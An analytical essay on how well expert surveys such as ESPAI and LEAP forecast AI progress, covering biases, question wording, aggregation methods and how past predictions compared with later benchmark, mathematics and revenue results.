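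A single wrong forecast is weak evidence of the forecaster's motives. In 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata, who reviewed public forecasts in the LessWrong forum post *2025 in AI predictions*, judged this false in the relevant sense, though readers disagreed about what he meant by 90% of code. An optimist with no investors to please could have made the same prediction. In LEAP, where nobody raises money by answering, people from the AI industry gave much the same forecasts as economists and policy staff.

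Career choices can also bias forecasts, even when everyone answers honestly. Someone who thinks machines will match people soon is more likely to go into AI, and more likely still to work on AGI. In AI Impacts' data, the median date from AGI researchers since 2000 was 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers, though this gap is based on only 29 predictions. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats such gaps as a rough upper limit on the selection effect, because knowledge or over-optimism about one's own projects could explain some of the difference.

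### The 13-year shift after ChatGPT

ESPAI's date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The sceptic attributes this to ChatGPT, which gave millions of people a vivid, easily recalled example of a machine holding a conversation. Respondents with that example in mind may have overlooked what machines still couldn't do. However, a large revision can also be reasonable.

Suppose a researcher in 2022 thinks there is a 50% chance that larger language models will lead to HLMI around 2040, and a 50% chance that HLMI will require a new approach and arrive around 2080. Her average date is 2060. She then sees AI abilities that she considers three times as likely if the first theory is true. She should raise that theory's probability to 75%, which moves her average date ten years earlier, to 2050. A shift that large can be a correct response to evidence, so the size of the shift in ESPAI's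 forecasts can't show whether its respondents were learning or overreacting.

Respondents' answers to other questions could help show whether they had learned from ChatGPT or were simply more excited about AI. ChatGPT was strong evidence about writing essays and code, and weak evidence about folding laundry. If respondents had learned from it, their dates for writing and coding should have moved most, whereas general excitement should have moved all their dates together.

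Later revisions provide another test of whether researchers overreacted to ChatGPT. If someone handles evidence well, future changes in her probability of an event such as HLMI by 2045 should average out to zero, because if she expected to raise it next year, she should raise it now. If researchers overreacted, their probabilities should tend to fall as the novelty fades, and if they reacted too little, their probabilities should tend to keep rising. ESPAI's date came forward by another five years in 2024, which counts slightly against overreaction. But more powerful systems also came out in the meantime, so respondents had new reasons to revise.

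A sensible forecaster's opinion should move only a limited amount in total. If she starts at probability p, the squares of all her later changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the outcome is known. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, up to 80% and back to 50% already has a total of 4 × 0.3² = 0.36 while the outcome is still unknown. One such case could be chance, but the same pattern across many unrelated questions would show that forecasters were overreacting to news. LEAP's repeated questions would allow this test.

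ESPAI's dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) suggest that some of the movement is noise. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, another LessWrong post, lists them as 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. It is hard to think of anything that happened between 2016 and 2022 that should have made researchers expect full automation to come 28 years later. If the forecast can move that far without a good reason, part of the 48-year drop in 2023 could also be noise.

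Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier, and they think agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. This is true only to the extent that the methods are independent. Prediction-market traders and survey respondents read the same news, so they could overreact to it together. A model that uses measured spending on chips is less exposed to this problem, but its builder still has to choose how much computing power HLMI needs.

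### Biases that pull in opposite directions

Even if the sceptic is right about most of these biases, she can't yet tell whether 2042 is too early or too late. The field attracts optimists, which should make dates too early, but academic caution should make them too late, and anchoring can shift them either way. Suppose four independent biases could each push in either direction, two by about 10 years and two by about 5. The typical combined error would be √(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²), or about 16 years. That would be a good reason to treat 2042 as a much less precise forecast than it looks, but not to move it 16 years later, to 2058.

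The biases in expert dates may not be evenly balanced. In 2015, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* judged that all the substantial biases it could identify made dates too early, and that the selection of optimists accounted for about two decades. It still considered expert predictions "still potentially fairly informative" when combined. Shorter-term forecasts have erred in both directions. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and publications.

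Grace's case for surveys still applies, because an official who ignores AI researchers has to act on her own guess, which anchors and vivid events also affect, and she knows less about AI. Her guess would be better than the researchers' only if a career in AI added more bias than knowledge. That is possible, since such careers attract optimists and can make people rich. But the study that seemed to show experts predict no better than anyone else contained the spreadsheet mistake.

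The sceptic can suggest that the official use a formula instead of her own guess. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with professional judgement. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in only 8. Formulas have an advantage where signs are weak, because they apply the same rule every time. But a reliable formula needs a body of similar cases, and HLMI has never been achieved. Somebody would have to choose which trend to extend and the point at which it reaches human level. The official would have to leave that choice to AI researchers or to somebody who knows less about AI.

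## How wording and arithmetic change the date

Even if AI researchers had no biases, the forecast date would still depend on how the question was worded and how thousands of answers were combined into one year. Portfolio (2026) reports that in the 2024 round of ESPAI, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task (HLMI) by 2042 and a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation (FAOL) by 2098. A student might choose a different career depending on which date she heard.

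### Every task or every occupation

The gap between the two dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so 56 years is the smallest yet. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap, but they list some possible explanations, each of which a survey could test.

One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume no major disruption to science. In 2023, the combined forecast for 2047 was 50% for HLMI and roughly 17% for FAOL. If both terms describe the same achievement and only the risk of disruption separates the forecasts, researchers must see about a one-in-three chance of avoiding a disruption before 2047, since that would reduce 50% to 17%. The implied two-in-three chance of disruption seems too pessimistic for this to be the main explanation. AI Impacts could test it by giving both groups the same instruction. If the difference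 in wording is the cause, the dates should move closer together.

Respondents to the FAOL question also answer other questions first. They give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last that machines can take over. Full automation requires machines to take over even the hardest occupation, so someone who has just thought about that occupation will probably give a later date. Respondents to the HLMI question are not asked these questions first and may picture a typical task. If this explains the gap, HLMI dates should move later when the organisers first ask people to name the last task that machines will master.

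Grace and colleagues also suggest that the word "occupations" may make people think of physical work more than "tasks" does. The 2023 answers give this little support. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be automated late, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or the sciences (77), ahead of healthcare (56). Researchers also gave even odds that a machine could wire a new house within 17 years, so manual work seems unlikely to delay FAOL until 2116.

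Some respondents may have taken "full automation of labor" to mean that machines have actually replaced everyone, although the definition excludes adoption. The organisers could ask people to restate the definition after they answer. If this misreading causes the gap between the dates for full automation and those for HLMI, respondents who restate the definition correctly should give full automation dates close to the HLMI ones.

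Researchers may also sincerely think a job is more than its tasks, in which case they haven't made a mistake. The most useful experiment would be to show the same people both definitions side by side. If they still gave dates decades apart, the gap would reflect a real belief, but if they made the dates match, the wording probably caused the original difference.

Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they joined it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 more years, which is closer to the 24 years for HLMI than the 93 for FAOL. But machines could match people in one area, such as recognising images, long before they can do every job.

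### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also randomly assigns each respondent one of two answer forms. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw 2023 answers, the median researcher with the fixed-probabilities form gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. With the fixed-years form, both periods were twice as long, at 10 and 40 years.

The difference remained after Grace's team fitted and averaged the curves. HLMI reached a 50% chance after 17 years with the fixed-probabilities form and after 34 years with the fixed-years form. With only one form, the headline date would have been 2040 or 2057. The team weighted the two forms equally and published a date of 2047.

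Because the forms went out at random, the two groups of respondents should have had much the same opinions. The effect also appears for single occupations. For retail salespeople, the median answer on the fixed-years form was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of those with the other form expected a 50% chance sooner.

One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities form assumes HLMI will eventually become 90% likely, so a sceptic can express doubt only by entering an enormous number of years. On the fixed-years form, she can enter 0% three times. This may explain some of the difference, but not why the median researcher, who is not that sceptical, also gives later dates on the fixed-years form. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate.

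### From three answers to a curve

ESPAI's analysts fit a gamma curve, a common model for waiting times, to each respondent's three points. The curve has two adjustable numbers, one that sets its shape and one that stretches it along the time axis.

The curve is easy to fit to the answers of someone who gave the median fixed-probabilities responses of 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. With a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years, it reaches 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

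Other respondents' answers are harder to fit, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't match three points. The analysts choose the curve with the smallest total squared error in probability, so a miss of five percentage points counts equally at 50% and at 99%. In one case Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave a 10% chance that a milestone would take more than 150 years, but the fitted curve implies a 0.02% chance. He judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor.

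He then replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined results barely changed. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why. The choice of curve can badly distort one person's forecast, but it adds little error to ESPAI's headline date.

### From many curves to one date

The choice of average matters more. Averaging the years themselves would be useless because a few people entered enormous numbers. The median answer for how long until FAOL becomes 50% likely was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Grace's team instead averages everyone's probabilities for each year.

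Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year. In the early years, the median is lower than the mean, because a few people who expect machines very soon pull the mean up. In later years, it is higher, because people who expect machines extremely late, or never, pull the mean down. The median curve therefore rises more steeply than the mean curve, which makes the group look more certain.

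The median can be unstable when opinion splits into two camps, as it does on whether FAOL will arrive by 2080 or 2100. If 51 of 100 researchers say 2% and 49 say 98%, the median is 2%. If two of the 51 change their answer to 98%, the median jumps to 98%, while the mean rises only from 49% to 51%. Adamczewski himself has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement.

He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme opinions more influence. It combines forecasts of 1% and 10% into about 3%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into about 1%, while the ordinary mean is close to 5% in both cases. But if one respondent says 0% and nobody says 100%, this method gives 0% for the whole group. ESPAI has many answers of exactly 0% or 100%, so he couldn't use the method without first changing those answers.

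His other major choice was to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, reasoning that both describe nearly the same event. The table compares his result for 2023 with his recalculation of the result under the earlier method.

| Question | How he combined the curves | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
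| Both pooled | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone. Using the median causes this, since pooling by itself could not.

*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a forum post that quotes Adamczewski's analysis, offers a bet to people who expect AI much sooner than the median expert. But the pooled date of 2073 is later than 2047 mainly because it includes the FAOL answers, so it doesn't show that researchers expect HLMI any later. And if they really think occupations are harder to automate than tasks, 2073 isn't a forecast of either HLMI or FAOL.

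Adamczewski's defence of pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers is reasonable. Grace's team already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, and he thinks readers will remember only one number whatever the organisers do. He looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both. Pooling would at least make it harder to choose the more exciting result.

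He would avoid giving a single date if possible. In his summary, experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. He also recommends showing how much they disagree. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

### The chance of HLMI by 2040

In the 2023 round, the combined forecast for HLMI was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The simplest way to estimate the chance by 2040 is to draw a straight line between those two points. The year 2040 is 13 years into the 20-year gap, so the estimate is 10% + (13/20) × 40% = 36%.

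A straight line is only one way to connect the two published points. If HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't arrived already, its probability rises quickly at first and then more slowly. A curve of this kind that starts in 2023 and reaches 50% after 24 years passes 10% in about 2027, matching the published figure, and gives 1 − 0.5^(17/24), or 39%, by 2040. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points rises slowly at first and gives 32%. All three curves fit the published figures, so quoting the straight-line estimate of 36% without a margin would be too precise.

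The answer form makes a bigger difference. With the fixed-probabilities form, the chance by 2040 was 50%. With the fixed-years form, the mean answers were 18% within 10 years and 35% within 20, which puts the chance by 2040 at about 30%. For FAOL, with both forms combined, the chance by 2040 was about 12%.

### LEAP's 23% for rapid progress

LEAP's first survey described three possible worlds at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP members would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as "best matching the general level of AI progress". On average, experts said 23% would choose rapid and 28% slow. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these averages as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the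 slow one.

In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticised this on the Effective Altruism Forum. One objection was that a scenario can be the best match of three without coming true. A LEAP report author accepted this objection and promised to add the words "best matching" to the results.

The critic then pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote might have an 80% chance of winning. Similarly, a LEAP panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate but answer 23% for rapid progress because she expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

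Suppose she gives rapid progress a probability of p, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share b to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is pa + (1 − p)b, so we can work out p from her answer only if we also know a and b. She would answer about 23% if p is 10%, a is 70% and b is 18%, but also if p is 30%, a is 70% and b is 3%. We can't tell from the published figure which of these she believes.

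The LEAP author defended reporting the results as probabilities by appealing to intersubjective resolution, in which the panel's later votes settle the question. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can still count the votes and reward accurate predictions. That is a good reason to ask panelists how the vote will go, but a prediction about the vote is not a probability that rapid progress will occur. The institute could have asked for both and scored only the prediction about the vote.

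By 2 December, the institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but nobody can recover the probabilities panelists would have given if asked. Some panelists may also have misread the question and given a probability.

The critic also complained that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Panelists had no option for anything slower, so they may have treated this scenario as the minimum and given higher answers for the others. The LEAP author replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

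The software part of the scenario looks less extreme now. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 80% success on tasks that take people about three hours. But the scenario may have influenced the answers whether or not it was realistic. To find out, the institute would have to give some panelists a version in which progress nearly stops. According to LEAP, its surveys include tests of framing.

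LEAP's later question about AGI avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. The outcome is yes or no, depending on whether a majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so a percentage answer is a probability.

The institute's June 2026 post on these forecasts gives two inconsistent definitions of AGI. The main definition limits cost, while the one in a footnote has no cost limit but sets a stricter test, top human performance. A system that outperforms most lawyers but not the best ones could meet only the main definition, and one that outperforms the best lawyers at 20 times their cost could meet only the footnote's. The post presents the median date of 2050 with the main definition, so anyone who quotes the date should use that definition.

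### Trends and ranges

Changes over time are more reliable than any single date, as long as the organisers keep the wording and the arithmetic the same. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities form showed a statistically significant drop in the expected wait for HLMI between 2022 and 2023 (p = 0.0001). Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four venues added in 2023 held similar opinions to those from the original two, which makes it less likely that the larger invitation list caused the 13-year shift. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

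The FAOL date also moved earlier in both 2023 and 2024, so the direction of the trend since 2022 is the same for either question, but the size of the shift depends on what was asked. Among 32 specific tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was only one year. Someone who looked only at these tasks would have concluded that opinion had hardly changed that year, but the dates had less room to move because researchers already expected most of the tasks within about a decade.

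Respondents may also interpret the same words differently over time. In 2022, "every task" may have made a researcher think of driving and folding laundry. After a year of using ChatGPT, she might have thought of writing and coding instead. Her HLMI date would then move earlier even if she expected no faster progress on either kind of work. AI Impacts could check this by asking some respondents in each round which tasks they had in mind.

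A range across the wordings represents a single survey round better than one date does. In 2023, the estimated chance of HLMI by 2040 was between 30% and 50%, depending on the answer form, and the estimated chance of FAOL was about 12%. An official deciding how many radiologists to train might care more about the FAOL figure, because she needs to know whether machines can take over a whole job. Someone planning rules for AI systems that can do individual dangerous tasks would learn little from either figure and would do better to ask researchers about those tasks.

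## How earlier expert forecasts have turned out

Anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed, even if the question was poorly worded. Some forecasts from the first round of ESPAI, in 2016, can now be checked. Besides HLMI, respondents gave dates for 32 narrower tasks, from winning at poker to proving new theorems. Levermore (2023) judged that machines had publicly achieved ten of these tasks by February 2023, and estimated that the respondents' probabilities implied about nine.

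### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Levermore also scored two hypothetical sets of forecasts. The set that expected every task to take 1.5 times as long as the real respondents did scored 0.27, and the set that expected every task 1.5 times sooner scored 0.29. As of early 2023, the researchers' forecasts showed no obvious bias toward being too early or too late.

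Their score was barely better than the roughly 0.22 a forecaster would have got by giving every task the same 28% chance (nine in 32), so it shows little ability to predict which tasks would come first. But Levermore scored them harshly. If the median respondent gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he counted it as 10% for the whole period in between. When he randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that the researchers knew something about the order.

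The forecasts gave eight tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by the cut-off date. Machines had managed four of them: poker, sorting long lists, grouping unfamiliar images and answering factual questions. They had failed at folding laundry and at three computer games. They achieved six other tasks early, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. The median respondent had expected all six to take ten years.

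The table brings some of the tasks up to date. Its dates differ slightly from Levermore's because they come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which combines both answer forms.

| Task | Even odds by about | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
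| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
| Transcribe noisy speech | 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | Probably met in March 2023 |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 | Met by February 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | Claimed in November 2025 |
| Find and prove publishable theorems | 2059 | Claimed in October 2026 |

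The poker date is for Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player games. For the essay, the best evidence is OpenAI's report that GPT-4 earned the top mark on the American AP history exam, which includes essays. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates in which the best student scored 90. The companies reported these last two results themselves, but if DeepSeek's is right, the Putnam milestone took less than ten years, when researchers had expected it to take 34.

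Researchers later pushed many of these dates back. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks from the 2016 survey with later rounds and found that 15 predictions had moved later and three earlier. Some of this shift may come from the survey's design, because the team kept every old task whether or not machines had already done it. In 2023 the survey still asked how many years it would take for a machine to win at poker, and a respondent who didn't know that Pluribus had already beaten professional players would have given a future date.

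Respondents in the 2023 round gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to download and fine-tune a large language model without help. AI can probably already do this task, which was new to the survey that year. The research group Epoch AI reports that by the end of 2025, AI had slightly passed the human-expert baseline on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning a small language model, though that score covered only five of the seven problems. Respondents also gave at least even odds by 2028 to building a payment-processing site, another new task, and to imitating a new song by a popular musician, which was already on the 2016 list. These two are harder to settle because they would require a security audit and a blind listening test, respectively.

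### An unsolved problem in mathematics

Respondents in 2023 expected machines to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the median date from the December 2024 round at about 2054. Twenty-one months after that round, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions.

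Nobody had formally validated the proof when Todd published his comparison on 24 October 2026, and he thinks that could take several years. The institute's rules require publication and then a two-year wait to see whether mathematicians accept the result. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many include computer-checked proofs, and the company warns that the others could contain errors. If most of the manuscripts are correct, machines will also have met the 2016 milestone about publishable theorems, more than 30 years early. The claimed Navier–Stokes proof still needs its own referees, because correct proofs of other theorems can't confirm it.

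If the proof holds, researchers will have predicted a wait of about 29 years for something that took less than two. That would be a large error, though someone who gave even odds by 2054 could still have allowed a few percent for the next two years. LEAP's question was easier because it also counted AI that substantially helps people solve one of the prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A correct proof in 2026 would surprise them, but they had allowed for something like it.

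### What LEAP's panelists expected for 2026

Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist and co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares the panel's forecasts with events up to autumn 2026. The table combines his figures with the Forecasting Research Institute's figures on METR's measure of the length of software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
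|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Under 32% for most panelists | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Well under 23% on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
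| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd forecast scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. A model got close to his 2030 figure more than three years early.

The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less certain than it looks, because scores vary widely with the difficulty level reported (easy, medium or hard) and the number of attempts allowed. In the June 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems at the first attempt and none of the hard ones. Todd's figure, also 53%, is for the end of 2025. The panel's forecast of 23% would make little sense for the medium problems, since a model had already scored 53% on them, so the question was probably about the hard ones. In that case the forecast was far too low, unless Todd's figure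 is for the medium problems and so can't count against the panel.

Checking forecasts before the year ends can also make the panel seem to have underestimated progress more than it did. A new result can show at any time that a forecast of the highest score by December was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may still prove too optimistic.

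The typical panelist in LEAP's survey forecast as if AI progress had returned to an older, slower trend, which may help explain the error. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of task AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record on METR's measure for 80% success was 1.5 hours. Doubling every seven months from there gives about 3.4 hours at the end of December, which is the experts' median. Doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours, close to Todd's prediction of six.

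Todd traces his early misses to the same doubt about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. In early 2025 he couldn't tell, so he often forecast something halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. He also made the common mistake of extrapolating benchmark scores in percentage points instead of growth rates. A score that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled, so if that pace continues, a model at 10% will next reach 20%, whereas adding two points gives 12%.

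If most panelists made the same assumption about the trend, the five rows of the table reflect a single shared mistake. They would then be only weak evidence that experts always underestimate how fast AI will progress.

### Opposite views of AGI, similar scores

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals recruited through social media and a newsletter. Half of them thought HLMI would arrive by 2030, and 90% by 2040, much sooner than ESPAI's respondents expect.

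The forecasters' median predictions for benchmarks were good. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model reached 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming fixes, they expected 88% and the result was 80.9%. Their predictions were too low for simple computer tasks (60% predicted, 72.6% achieved) and cybersecurity contests (62% predicted, 82% achieved). Some of them had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because such scores could bring more scrutiny.

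The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but this explains less than a quarter of the error. Even with the right figure and the fastest growth many of them had in mind, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Their median forecasts also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for autonomy risk and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. The forecasters overestimated only public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology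 as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gives an official no reason to prefer either group's date. People with very different dates may also agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI points to Eli Lifland, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who argues that AGI is decades away. An important disagreement between them is how well a high benchmark score predicts the ability to do real work.

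The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to its 2022 tournament found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall but differed on AI. It looked at three benchmarks and at whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. For the outcomes that occurred, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems achieved the gold medal in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. The typical specialist had expected it in 2030. Someone unsure which group forecasts better should raise their odds in favor of the specialists nearly fourfold because of that one result, but only for similar questions.

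### Predictions that came too early

The results differ when people choose for themselves what to predict. jessicata graded 11 public predictions about 2025 and found that eight overestimated AI. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best model scored 37.2%. A third expected an agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Only one of the 11 clearly underestimated AI, and it was jessicata's own. She warns that people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make notable short-term predictions.

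A smaller collection gives a similar result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous forecasts by 4 September 2026 and counted only one as a hit, the Olympiad gold medal. The site credits that forecast to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky because of a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had publicly given the medal a chance of at least 16%, and Christiano 8%, so Yudkowsky was closer, but he hadn't predicted that it would happen.

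One of the forecasts that missed came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024. AI Forecast Ledger graded him on employment, although his stated reason was about how well machines would read scans, which is only part of the job. A health ministry that had followed his advice would now be short of radiologists, whether or not he was right about the machines.

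Forecasts of slow economic change have held up so far. In early 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or national output by now, and he judges that it hasn't had one. These forecasts deserve only a little credit, because it is safe to predict no large change in an economy in most years. They would deserve more if they had also correctly predicted how soon the effects would appear.

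### Why surveys run late and company leaders run early

Surveys can predict events too late and public figures can predict them too early, even if both groups are equally well informed. Suppose a thousand people predict the date of the same event, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of three years. A survey that got answers from everyone would be right on average. If only the tenth with the earliest dates announce them publicly, those dates will be about five years too early on average. People who run AI companies are an even more selected group, because someone who thought AGI was 50 years away would probably have started a different business.

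Selection can't explain why survey forecasts were too late. Todd found two more likely causes in his own forecasts. He expected fast progress to fade, and he tended to add percentage points when he should have multiplied. Company staff are less prone to both errors because they may see results months before the public does.

The two groups also forecast different kinds of events. LEAP asks panelists to predict scores on named tests, while executives predict what AI will do in the world. Amodei's forecast about code and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 depended on what customers and managers did as well as what the models could do. AI Forecast Ledger counts both as misses. Todd thinks anyone who expected what company leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

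*AI 2027*, written by people outside the AI companies, describes AI systems automating AI research within a few years. According to Todd, events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it forecast. But it underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

### Wind turbines and solar panels

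Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008), in *Expert assessments of future photovoltaic technologies*, asked 18 specialists about the future price of solar panels. Only seven thought it more likely than not that any type of panel would reach $0.30 per watt by 2030. Manufacturers were selling panels at around that price by about 2020.

Wind energy offers a cleaner comparison because the same team surveyed experts twice. In *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016), Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed 163 experts, whose median forecast was that costs would fall by 24–30% by 2030 and by 35–41% by 2050. Costs then fell much faster than forecast. When Wiser's team repeated the survey in 2020, the new cost forecasts for 2050 were about half those made five years earlier. Respondents had started from the new, lower costs and again expected a steady fall. ESPAI's forecast dates for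 HLMI have shifted similarly, mostly after systems like ChatGPT had appeared.

In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert and statistical forecasts of energy costs with actual costs in 2019. Both methods had underestimated progress for almost every technology, so experts' timidity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The team suspects that changes in policies and markets across the energy sector were the cause. Large investments in AI could have led forecasters to underestimate its progress in the same way.

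Lowering every wind cost forecast to correct for this years-long bias would soon have produced errors too. After 2021, interest rates and steel prices rose, and so did the cost of new wind farms.

### Correcting a date for 2040

The crudest correction would shorten every forecast in proportion to how much researchers have overestimated past waits. If OpenAI's proof is right, machines solved a famous problem in about one-seventeenth of the time the 2024 respondents expected. Dividing the same respondents' 18-year forecast for HLMI by 17 gives a date around January 2026, which has passed without HLMI. The laundry forecast would suggest the opposite correction. Respondents in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker in 5.6 years, and none had after 6.7. Lengthening the wait for HLMI in proportion moves it to the mid-2040s at the earliest.

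Those two answers conflict because researchers have underestimated progress on some kinds of work and overestimated it on others. HLMI requires machines that can do every task, so success in mathematics can't bring it forward by itself while no machine can fold clothes or wire a house as well as a person. That success would help if AI that is good at mathematics and code also sped up robotics research, which is close to what believers in an intelligence explosion expect. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so the recent underestimates are stronger evidence that LEAP's date of 2050 is too late than that ESPAI's date of 2042 is too late.

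Even for office work, a benchmark is an easier version of the job. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. If benchmark scores rise faster than AI's ability to do useful work, a forecaster who underestimated the scores might still be right about AGI. AI revenue also grew much faster than forecasters expected, which is some evidence against such a gap. But customers will pay for a tool that does a tenth of a job, so $100 billion in revenue doesn't show that AI can do a whole job.

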